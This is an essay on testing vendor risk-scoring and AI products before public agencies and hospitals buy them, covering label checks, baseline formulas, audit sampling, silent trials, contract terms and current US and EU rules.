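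The next step is to compare the outcome label with case files. Staff might draw 100 files in which the outcome is recorded and 100 in which it is not. Someone who can see neither the label nor the score then reads each file and decides what happened. The second 100 are needed to find outcomes the label missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns that the common practice of checking only flagged records misses such errors when AI labels the records. In that paper, a language model and a person read each record independently and quote the phrase that decided their answer, and a written rule settles disagreements. If there are too many records, the person reads those the model marked as positive or unclear, those where another data field contradicts the model, and a random sample of the others.

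A small random sample can contain almost no cases when the outcome is rare. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their sepsis definitions by reviewing 35 random patient records. If they drew the records from all encounters, only about one of the 35 patients would have had sepsis.

Whoever reads the files must also judge each case on what the system is meant to identify, which here was the need for extra care. The bills behind the cost score were accurate, so checking them against the database would have found nothing wrong. A nurse who judged from the files which patients needed extra care could have noticed that the scores favoured the wrong people.

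### Run the product and a formula on the same recent cases

The tester sets aside the agency's most recent cases with known outcomes and hides the outcomes from the vendor. An analyst fits a formula to older cases, using two to five variables that experienced staff would name, such as age and number of previous reports. The vendor may train its product locally on the same older cases. All records about one person or family go into either the older set or the recent set, so that neither method scores better because its training data included the same person or a relative.

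The tester then scores the recent cases with the product, the formula and any public score, such as NEWS. Each method may use only information available when staff had to decide. The tester mainly compares the methods at the number of flags the agency can handle, since AUROC also reflects thresholds that nobody will use.

Before anyone sees the results, the buyer decides how much better than the formula the product must perform. Suppose the product costs $50,000 a year more than the formula, and the agency would pay $2,000 to find one more true case. The product must then find 25 more true cases a year. With 500 flags a year, its PPV must be five percentage points higher.

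### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 cases a year, of which 500 are true, a base rate of 5%. It can investigate 500 cases. Random selection would find 25 true cases, the product finds 90 and the formula finds 100. The share of investigated cases that are true (the PPV) is therefore 5%, 18% and 20%, respectively.

Both methods are clearly better than random choice, but the two-point difference between them could easily be chance. If the two lists were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

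√(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 4.9 points either side of the result, from a 2.9-point advantage for the product to a 6.9-point advantage for the formula.

Detecting a real difference of two points takes far more cases. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, each list would need this many flagged cases:

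*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

At 500 flags a year, that would take 12 years.

The lists aren't independent, though, because both come from the same 10,000 cases. Suppose 350 names appear on both lists and 75 of them are true cases. Those names add 75 to each total, so they can't affect the difference. Only the other 150 names on each list matter:

| | Names | True cases |
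|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 350 | 75 |
| Only on the formula's list | 150 | 25 |
| Only on the product's list | 150 | 15 |

The paired comparison is between 25 true cases in 150 names and 15 in 150. The 95% interval around the two-point difference is only ±2.3 points, but it still includes zero. Reaching 80% power would now require about 1,350 flagged cases per list instead of 6,000. That number depends on how much the lists overlap. If they shared only 200 names, including 45 true cases, each list would need about 3,300.

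The agency can decide without waiting for those cases. It required the product to have a five-point advantage, and even the wider interval has an upper limit of 2.9. The test is good evidence that the product isn't worth its price, although it hasn't shown that the formula is better.

### Random audits for missing outcomes

The example assumes that the agency knows the outcome of every case, but a fraud office knows it only for the people it investigated. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that this makes it impossible, without further assumptions, to determine a model's average error or any difference between groups that depends on the true outcome. An analyst can estimate the missing outcomes, but the estimates may be badly wrong if investigators chose cases for reasons that aren't in the records.

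The remedy is to investigate some cases at random. In the example, investigators would check the 300 names that appear on only one list, without knowing which method picked them. They would also check 200 people drawn at random from the 9,350 on neither list. About eight of those 200 would be true cases, which implies that both methods missed roughly 370. This estimate is imprecise, since the real number could be from about 160 to 720, but a vendor's PPV does not measure missed cases.

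These checks would use a full year's capacity and find only about 48 true cases, around half as many as the agency would find by following the formula's list. An agency that can't accept that could check a random half of each group and accept wider intervals, or spread the work over two years.

Some methods are meant to give the same information from fewer audits. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which estimates how bad a model's worst errors could be, compared ways of choosing which hidden outcomes to audit. After about 16% of outcomes were audited, a targeted method had removed a median of 61% of the initial uncertainty, while random choice had removed 16%. This comparison probably understates the value of random audits, because the paper keeps its original bounds for every unaudited case, while a random sample also supports a direct estimate for those cases. Random selection is also easier to explain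 to a court or a claimant.

An agency may prefer to repair a selective sample it already has. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a way to add some cases and drop others so that the sample better resembles the population. The method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the true outcome is unrelated to which ones the agency originally audited. Audits prompted by anonymous tips would break that assumption, because a tip is often about something not in the records.

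### Silent mode, staff capacity and errors by group

If the product passes on old cases, the buyer runs it in silent mode. The tester recalculates a sample of live scores from the original records, which can reveal faults like the one that gave Allegheny's staff wrong scores.

The run must be long enough to include a useful number of outcomes. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's second sepsis model silently for five and a half months without changing the version or the calibration. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions. That was enough for a model of length of stay, which every patient has. If the outcome occurred in 5% of admissions, the same run would include only about 50 events.

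Many silent trials leave out the most important part, which is checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found on site. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published from 2015 to 2025. They overwhelmingly reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer described this check. The review also found no formal guidelines for these trials. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden argues that silent trials should become mandatory.

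During the silent run, the buyer compares the number of flags with the staff available to respond to them. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed cases would have had the sepsis model flag about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was twice as high but still flagged 36% of them. A hospital would do better to set the threshold by how many extra checks its nurses can make in a shift, then measure how many cases the model catches. The buyer should also count how many flagged cases staff had not already recognized.

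The tester then compares missed cases and false flags by group. Totals can conceal large differences, as Galdón-Clavell found in an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, which uses a vendor's platform to search for candidates. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-level salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the rate for men. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up almost 16% of the city's labour force. An error table can't show who is missing from the data, so the tester must also compare the people scored with the population the agency serves.

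Results for small groups should carry a warning. If a minority accounts for 50 of the 500 true cases in the example, the formula might catch ten of them. If it caught only five, its sensitivity for that group would be halved, but the drop could be due to chance. The tester should then report that there is too little data to judge, and should not conclude that the system treats the group fairly.

### A limited live trial with a stopping rule

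A product that passes in silent mode may still fail to improve decisions. The buyer can test this by randomly choosing which teams or weeks get the product's flags and which get the formula's. Comparing the product with no flags would be misleading, because any alert may prompt a busy team to act. During the trial, a flag should lead only to a human review, never directly to a penalty or a stopped payment.

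The stopping rule needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the product later passes with a PPV of 25%. The agency could agree to stop if fewer than 15 of the first 100 flagged cases are true ones. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the PPV were really 25%, but about 93% of the time if it had fallen to 10%. The rule would usually miss a fall to 18%, so it guards against a very large drop but can't replace the full comparison.

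Such a rule would have worked well for Britain's housing benefit score, which had a hit rate of 64% in its pilot and 37% afterwards. If the department had agreed to stop unless at least 50 of the first 100 live reviews found a wrong award, it would almost certainly have had to stop.

Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee models in use, found repeated calls for ways to retire models but little direct evidence of how organisations do it. The buyer should therefore name who will make that decision and what method staff will go back to, which could be the formula.

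### Who runs the test and what the contract must allow

The vendor may install the software and comment on the plan, but somebody else, such as a university, a public auditor or analysts from another agency, should choose the cases and calculate the results. The official who proposed the purchase shouldn't run the test either, because they also have a stake in the outcome. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend independent audits and pilots alongside vendors' own disclosures. They point out that buyers often rely on certificates such as SOC 2, which cover a company's general practices, and that no comparable certificate exists for how a model behaves.

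A buyer has the most leverage before it signs, but contracts rarely give much space to the right to test. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3% of the provisions, and terms on fairness and accountability made up 2.4%. State contracts in a separate set lasted seven years on average. If a vendor won't give access without a contract, the buyer can sign a short paid pilot that ends automatically unless the product reaches the agreed margin.

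The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a good starting point, but they need additions for this test:

| Subject | Model clauses | What the test also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The supplier tests before delivery, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks | An independent tester and a comparison with a simple formula |
| Required accuracy | A blank annex for the parties to fill in | The margin, the number of flags and the outcome label |
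| Data access | The supplier gives auditors all the information they need | Every score, including those of unflagged cases, with its time and model version |
| Publication | The buyer may publish an audit's conclusions | The method and full counts, without the vendor's approval |
| Retesting | An audit once a year or after a "substantial modification" | A retest after any change to the model, inputs or threshold |
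| Cost | The buyer pays the auditor, plus a reasonable fee to the supplier unless the supplier has broken the terms | A price for the first test, agreed in the tender |

The retesting clause might not cover planned retraining, even if the retraining made the predictions worse, because it defines a substantial modification as a change that the supplier's initial assessment did not foresee. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update really minor and says that the accompanying commentary offers little help with putting the clauses into practice.

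Access to unflagged cases is the contract term buyers are most likely to overlook. In Barcelona, the platform returned a list of candidates, and nobody recorded who was left out. The vendor also withheld its matching logic and any fairness tests from the agency and the auditor. As a result, the agency couldn't check whether the search had excluded suitable people.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations about transparency and accuracy can make negotiations with vendors drag on or fail. This test requires less disclosure than many transparency rules would, because the tester needs the scores but not the formula behind them. A vendor therefore can't reasonably cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse it.

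### The step that would have caught each failure

| System | Step | What the buyer would have found |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Simple formula | A tie on accuracy |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Recent local cases | Far fewer deaths and injuries than the scores implied |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Silent mode | Wrong live scores, if the fault was there from the start |
| Early Help Profiling System, Hackney | Count of flags new to staff | Very few unknown families |
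| MiDAS, Michigan | Label check | Fraud findings without evidence of fraud |
| Fraud flags, California | Random audit | Hundreds of thousands of legitimate claimants |
| Rotterdam welfare model | Required margin; errors by group | A small gain over random selection, and high scores for people with poor Dutch |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Limited live trial | More investigations and a new bias |
| Housing benefit score, Britain | Label check; stopping rule | Harmless changes counted as risk, then a low hit rate |
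| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Naming the decision | No useful warning before doctors acted |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Public score | Roughly a tie with NEWS |
| Cost score for care programmes | Label check | Sicker patients ranked below more expensive ones |
| nH Predict | Label check | Whether past stays ended for medical or financial reasons |
| WISeR | Random audit of denials | The share of refusals that were wrong |
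| English children's services models | Required margin | No model good enough |
| Wisconsin school warning system | Simple formula | Little gain over school and district facts |
| Greater Manchester questionnaire | Base-rate comparison | Predictions worse than treating every case alike |

Amsterdam and the English researchers did take this step. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model and eCART would probably have passed the test at most of the hospitals that tested them, but buyers would still have needed to set a local threshold.

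Michigan could have detected the problem with MiDAS by reviewing very few files. Suppose the state had required at least 90% of fraud findings to be correct, and had reviewed ten findings at random before sending any letters. If MiDAS had met that standard, four or more of the ten would have been wrong only about 1% of the time. The full review later found that 85% of automated findings were wrong. At that rate, a sample of ten would contain four or more errors over 99.9% of the time.

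Findings involving an investigator had a lower error rate, 44%, so testing them would have required a slightly larger sample. With 20 files and a limit of five errors, the state would have caught the problem about 93% of the time. But the test would have worked only if reviewers had used weekly wage records from employers instead of quarterly averages.

Kim and Kesari report that neither the MiDAS contract nor the one for its replacement included meaningful terms on independent performance audits.

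### Cost, rare events and delay

A small agency may have no analyst and too few cases to run a test alone, but it can test jointly with other agencies. In the larger set of contracts that Kim and Kesari examined, more than four in five came through a single cooperative purchasing programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. The members could also share the cost of a test. Ten agencies that each flag 500 cases a year would together have 5,000 flagged cases per list, enough to detect the two-point difference in the paired example.

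A pooled result can still be wrong for one agency in the pool, because the right threshold may differ between sites, as it did for Epic's sepsis model. Each agency should check its own threshold and read a small sample of its own files. An agency with too few cases to fit a formula can borrow one from a similar agency and test it the same way.

The median state AI contract is worth about $1 million, according to Kim and Kesari, so a test that cost $50,000 would add 5% to the price. That is harder to justify for a cheap tool with little effect on anyone. San José deals with this by sorting purchases by risk and requiring an impact assessment, a vendor form and testing only for high-risk ones.

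Rare outcomes are harder to test. If a product had flagged about half of Allegheny's 21 child deaths and critical injuries, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would have been roughly plus or minus 21 percentage points. Pooling data would help, as would testing against a more common outcome and then checking it against the rare one, as Allegheny did with hospital injuries. If neither is possible, the buyer should be very reluctant to purchase a score for that outcome, because the vendor probably has too few events to know whether the score works.

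Delay matters most when the product is good, because a hospital that spent six months testing a model as accurate as eCART would lose six months of better warnings. However, the test on old cases needs no waiting and can run while engineers connect the product to the hospital's records. The hospital can also use NEWS in the meantime, so patients still have a warning score.

The most serious objection is that better predictions may not lead to better decisions. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study that found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. *AI as an intervention* also treats patient outcomes as the right standard but notes that randomised trials are expensive. It suggests a silent trial first, with an early outcome that tracks the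 one doctors care about. Accuracy tests are therefore best for ruling products out cheaply, and a buyer should claim a benefit only after a live trial has found one.

### When the product is a general language model

Some products now use general language models to summarise files, draft letters or carry out several steps of a task. If the product gives a risk rating, testers can compare it with the same formula on the same cases. If it writes summaries, the baseline is what staff write now. Readers can check both sets of summaries against the files and count errors and omissions, without knowing which summaries the product wrote.

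Unlike a regression, a language model may give different answers to the same facts. The tester should run each case several times, make trivial changes to the wording, and report how often the answer changes. Old cases are a less reliable test, because the model's training data may include published decisions or news stories about them. Cases that closed after the model's training ended avoid this problem.

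Updates are also harder to control, because the company that supplies the underlying model may change it without the vendor's involvement. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. The agency can then rerun a stored set of cases, which it keeps private so that they don't end up in later training data.

A good score on a public benchmark cannot replace these tests. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. None met all of their criteria, which include realistic public-sector tasks and measures of both cost and fairness. The researchers also cite evidence that running costs can differ between agents by orders of magnitude, so the tester should record the cost of each completed case.

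In silent mode, an agent that can send emails or change records could still affect people even though staff don't see its output. The tester therefore has to run it in a copy of the agency's system with no outside connection, and log the actions it attempts. The copy can't reproduce how a claimant would have replied to a letter, so the live trial should begin with a member of staff approving every action.

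## What current rules require before deployment

None of the rules in this table requires a buyer to compare a product with a simple formula before using it. Most let the developer run the tests, and the rules that produce more independent results mostly do so once a system is in use.

| Rule and status | Who tests | On whose data | Baseline | Before or after use | Results published | Who can stop use |
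|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, US federal use of AI (in force) | The agency, or the vendor for it | The agency's choice | The existing process, but numbers are optional | Before, then monitoring | Short inventory entries | The agency |
| M-25-22, US federal purchases of AI (in force) | The agency "where practicable"; the vendor may do it | The agency's, hidden from the vendor | None | Both | Not required | The agency |
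| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Usually the provider | The provider's | None; the provider sets its own thresholds | Before sale | Accuracy figures go to the buyer | National regulators |
| US model information rule for health records software (since 2025; repeal proposed that December) | Nobody has to test on outside data | Any | None | Information available during use | To users only | Nobody under this rule |
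| US medical device review (narrowed in January 2026) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's | Often a similar device already on sale | Before sale | Summary | Food and Drug Administration |
| California pretrial law (since 2020) | The local pretrial agency | Local, if available | None | After, at least every three years | Yes | The agency |
| Medicare fraud system certification (three years, now over) | Medicare, checked by the inspector general | Medicare's | None; savings against cost | After | Yes | The health department |
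| Utah prescribing pilot (since October 2026) | Physicians | Live patients | The physician's judgement | During use | Too recent | The state |

### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers how they buy it. Neither binds states, counties or private hospitals, so neither would have applied to COMPAS in Broward County or the Illinois child welfare score.

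M-25-21's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists predicting reoffending, detecting fraud in public services and assessing patients' risk as presumed high-impact uses. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the duties might not apply to a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS.

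Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. An agency that can't inspect a product's internal workings may study its outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. A reviewer from the same agency who had no part in developing the system then comments on the assessment but has no veto under the memorandum. An official also signs to accept the risk.

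The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. This is the closest either memorandum comes to requiring a baseline. However, the agency may support the comparison with "qualitative analysis" instead of numbers, and it need not include a simple formula in the comparison. An agency that had been choosing cases at random could have approved Rotterdam's model, because the model found somewhat more breaches than random selection.

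M-25-22 has better rules on test data. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. That data should closely resemble the cases the system will meet in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Contracts must also give the agency enough access and time for the evaluation. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, according to the OECD, and to renewals of older contracts.

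The memorandum requires an agency to test competing products before choosing one, but only "to the greatest extent practicable". It also allows the vendor to do the later testing if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to check. It protects the agency's right to share the results internally, which doesn't give outsiders access to them. Common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, are excluded.

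#### What agencies reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the required steps for high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 45 of the high-impact uses with pre-deployment testing in place and 82 with testing in progress. Agencies gave no answer for the other 318, though they may have done testing without reporting it. Some systems were not yet in use, so their tests may not have been due. But among high-impact systems in use, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information on managing risk.

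Those counts may not include later progress. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact uses, filled in the missing fields for the 90 it had deployed. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

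Agencies can also meet the deadline by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since office software rarely determines anyone's rights.

Some changes at Homeland Security are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes an update the department posted in July, three months late. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had reported about managing the risks. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. The agency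 also retired its Hurricane Score, which had rated people's risk of absconding from one to five since 2019, but the inventory entry doesn't show whether the score predicted badly.

Agencies across the government ruled that 110 uses in the presumed high-impact categories were not high-impact. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that this wording could be a loophole. Her concern is reasonable because nearly every risk score is given to a person who makes the final decision. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, but each agency judges its own systems.

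Hiring software shows how loosely "high-impact" can be interpreted. M-25-21 presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening for federal jobs is high-impact. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

Health and Human Services, the department responsible for Medicare, reported 447 uses of AI, only two of them high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to allocate care under public insurance is high-impact, which seems to cover Medicare's WISeR programme. The department could answer that clinicians make every decision to refuse care under WISeR.

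Formal waivers have mattered much less. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The one active waiver that FedScoop describes excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratory, did not class the tool as high-impact.

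Inspectors general can check some of what agencies report about themselves. In September 2026, the inspector general for the IRS found that the agency tracked data-quality checks on high-impact models inconsistently (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). These audits examine whether an agency followed the process, so they don't replace a test of whether its models predict well.

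### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk many systems that public bodies use to decide on benefits, assess the risk of reoffending or prioritise emergency calls. Its duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before then, as The National Law Review reported in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

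The main duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The test data must suit the people and places the provider intends the system for. However, the provider chooses the measures and thresholds, and it does not have to show that the system beats a simpler method.

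For nearly all the listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and even there the provider can avoid outside assessment by following official technical standards. AI in medical devices is checked more strictly, because device law already requires outside assessment for all but the lowest-risk products. A city that builds its own welfare fraud model, as Amsterdam did, counts as the provider and assesses its own compliance.

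Public bodies that use a high-risk system must separately assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. Such an assessment could have led Rotterdam to consider people with poor Dutch earlier, but it does not test the system's accuracy on local cases.

The Act might still help expose a label that measures the wrong outcome. Providers must document what their data are supposed to measure, so the maker of a score trained on cost would have to explain why it used cost to measure medical need. Regulators can demand this documentation and order a system off the market, but the provider would usually have approved the system before they reviewed it.

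### US health software

In the US, two sets of rules can apply to a hospital warning score, depending on what kind of software it is.

#### Model information in record systems

A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, applies to certified electronic records software such as Epic's. Since January 2025, developers that supply predictive models with this software have had to show users facts about each model, including its intended use, training data and test performance. The rule also has fields for who externally validated the model, in what setting and with what results.

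The developer does not have to arrange an external validation. If there isn't one, the software may mark that information as unavailable. Such a notice would still have helped hospitals considering the first version of Epic's sepsis model, since the lack of external validation is a good reason to run a local test. The information goes to the hospital's users, so researchers and patients may not see it.

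In December 2025 the health department's technology office proposed removing these model information requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. A hospital that wants the information would therefore be wise to require it in the contract instead of relying on the rule.

#### Decision support as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. Broadly, the exemption applies if the clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. A hurried nurse who sees only a score has little chance to review the reasons behind it. The FDA's 2022 guidance therefore listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device.

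After that guidance, hospitals kept using Epic's sepsis model without FDA authorisation, while the makers of eCART obtained clearance in 2024. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and left more software outside its review, including some tools that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

Most devices that go through review take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. No other rule in the table requires a comparison with another product. But the comparison is with a marketed device, so a new warning score can pass by matching an older commercial score without anyone testing it against NEWS.

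### Rules that come closer to independent testing

#### Pretrial risk scores

California's Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires agencies that use a pretrial risk score to validate it at least every three years. Each validation study must measure how well the score predicts missed court dates and new offences, and check for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must use local data or, if there are none, data from a similar place in California. The agency must publish the results, along with the items in the score and their weights.

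This rule is much stronger than the federal ones because it produces public evidence of how the score performs in the place that uses it. A county with those records and published weights could easily test the score against a two-variable formula based on age and past offences. But the law doesn't require that test, so a score can pass with an AUROC that the formula would match. The county may also start using the score before the study is done.

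Idaho's 2019 law instead lets the public inspect the information used to build or validate a pretrial tool, and developers may not refuse by claiming trade secrets. Defendants can also see how the tool calculated their own score. The law removes the obstacle that has kept outsiders from examining COMPAS in full, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will run a test.

#### Medicare's certified savings

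The most demanding check of a vendor-built system covered its reported savings rather than its predictive accuracy. The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required Medicare to use predictive software to find suspicious claims, and Medicare hired Northrop Grumman to build the Fraud Prevention System. The law also required the health department's inspector general to certify the reported savings for the first three years.

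For the first year, Medicare reported $115 million in savings, but the inspector general could not certify the figure because the underlying data and methods were inconsistent. The next two years' reports separated all the savings Medicare had identified from the part it was likely to keep:

| Year | Savings identified | Savings certified | Certified return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $211 million | $54 million | $1.34 |
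| Third | $454 million | $133 million | $2.84 |

The inspector general certified a little over a quarter of the headline amount in each year. Much of the rest was either improper payments that Medicare had identified but would probably never recover, or money it would not have paid out anyway. The system still paid for itself. A similar check would have been very useful in California, where the company's figure for prevented fraud was almost six times the state's.

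The certification came after launch and did not compare the system with a simple baseline. In the first year, the system produced leads for 536 new investigations and added information to 511 that were already open. Investigators might have recovered some of the money in the open cases without the system. To find out how much the predictions added, Medicare would have had to give investigators a comparable list of leads produced by a few simple rules.

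#### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's reported that month that the software may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

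The baseline here is a physician's judgement on the same patient, which the software would replace. Early errors should do little harm because a physician sees each prescription first. The comparison would be fairer if physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the software's, since people tend to approve a reasonable suggestion they wouldn't have made themselves.

The patient numbers are adequate for detecting common errors but small for detecting rare ones. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% is probably acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can kill. The state would also need to decide in advance how many corrections should halt the pilot, because a patient count doesn't set a standard for passing.

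### The case for lighter duties

Supporters of lighter rules argue that reviews delay useful technology. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that slow purchasing and security checks often leave agencies with outdated tools, according to FedScoop. This is a good argument against testing every product in the same depth, but a weaker one against M-25-21, because only about 12% of reported uses are high-impact and limited pilots can start without the full set of checks. Agencies also had a long time to prepare, since the Biden administration introduced similar requirements in March 2024.

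In Europe, supporters of the postponement said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Providers can reasonably ask for those standards before certifying a product for the whole EU market, but a city doesn't need them to compare a product with a formula on last year's cases.

The cost of testing is a more serious problem, especially for agencies with few people who could run a test. Brookings found that the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, while contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses that agencies gave details about. An agency without analysts will tend to use the option of letting the vendor test its own product. In Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026), an Agriculture Department technology official said staff cuts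 had made human oversight impractical.

An agency short of staff has good reason to share tests with other agencies, but not to skip them. Testing a system before purchase takes a few people several months, while reviewing every output takes staff for as long as the system runs. An agency that doesn't have the staff for that review has a greater need to know the error rate in advance.

Vendors also warn that strict terms will reduce competition. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, made a new AI clause mandatory. The trade group Alliance for Digital Innovation said that parts of the clause "could hamper technology companies" from selling to the public sector (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Palantir had asked the agency to withdraw the clause.

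Such warnings deserve some weight, because an agency with one bidder has little bargaining power. But the main complaints were about other terms. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement for "unbiased AI principles", most of which the agency later removed. A vendor could dislike both and still accept an accuracy test. Testing could also attract bidders, since it would let a small company show that its product is better than a well-known rival's.

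There is little evidence on how many bidders a testing requirement would deter. The federal government could gather some from its own purchases, but *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that agencies still needed to collect and apply lessons from buying AI.
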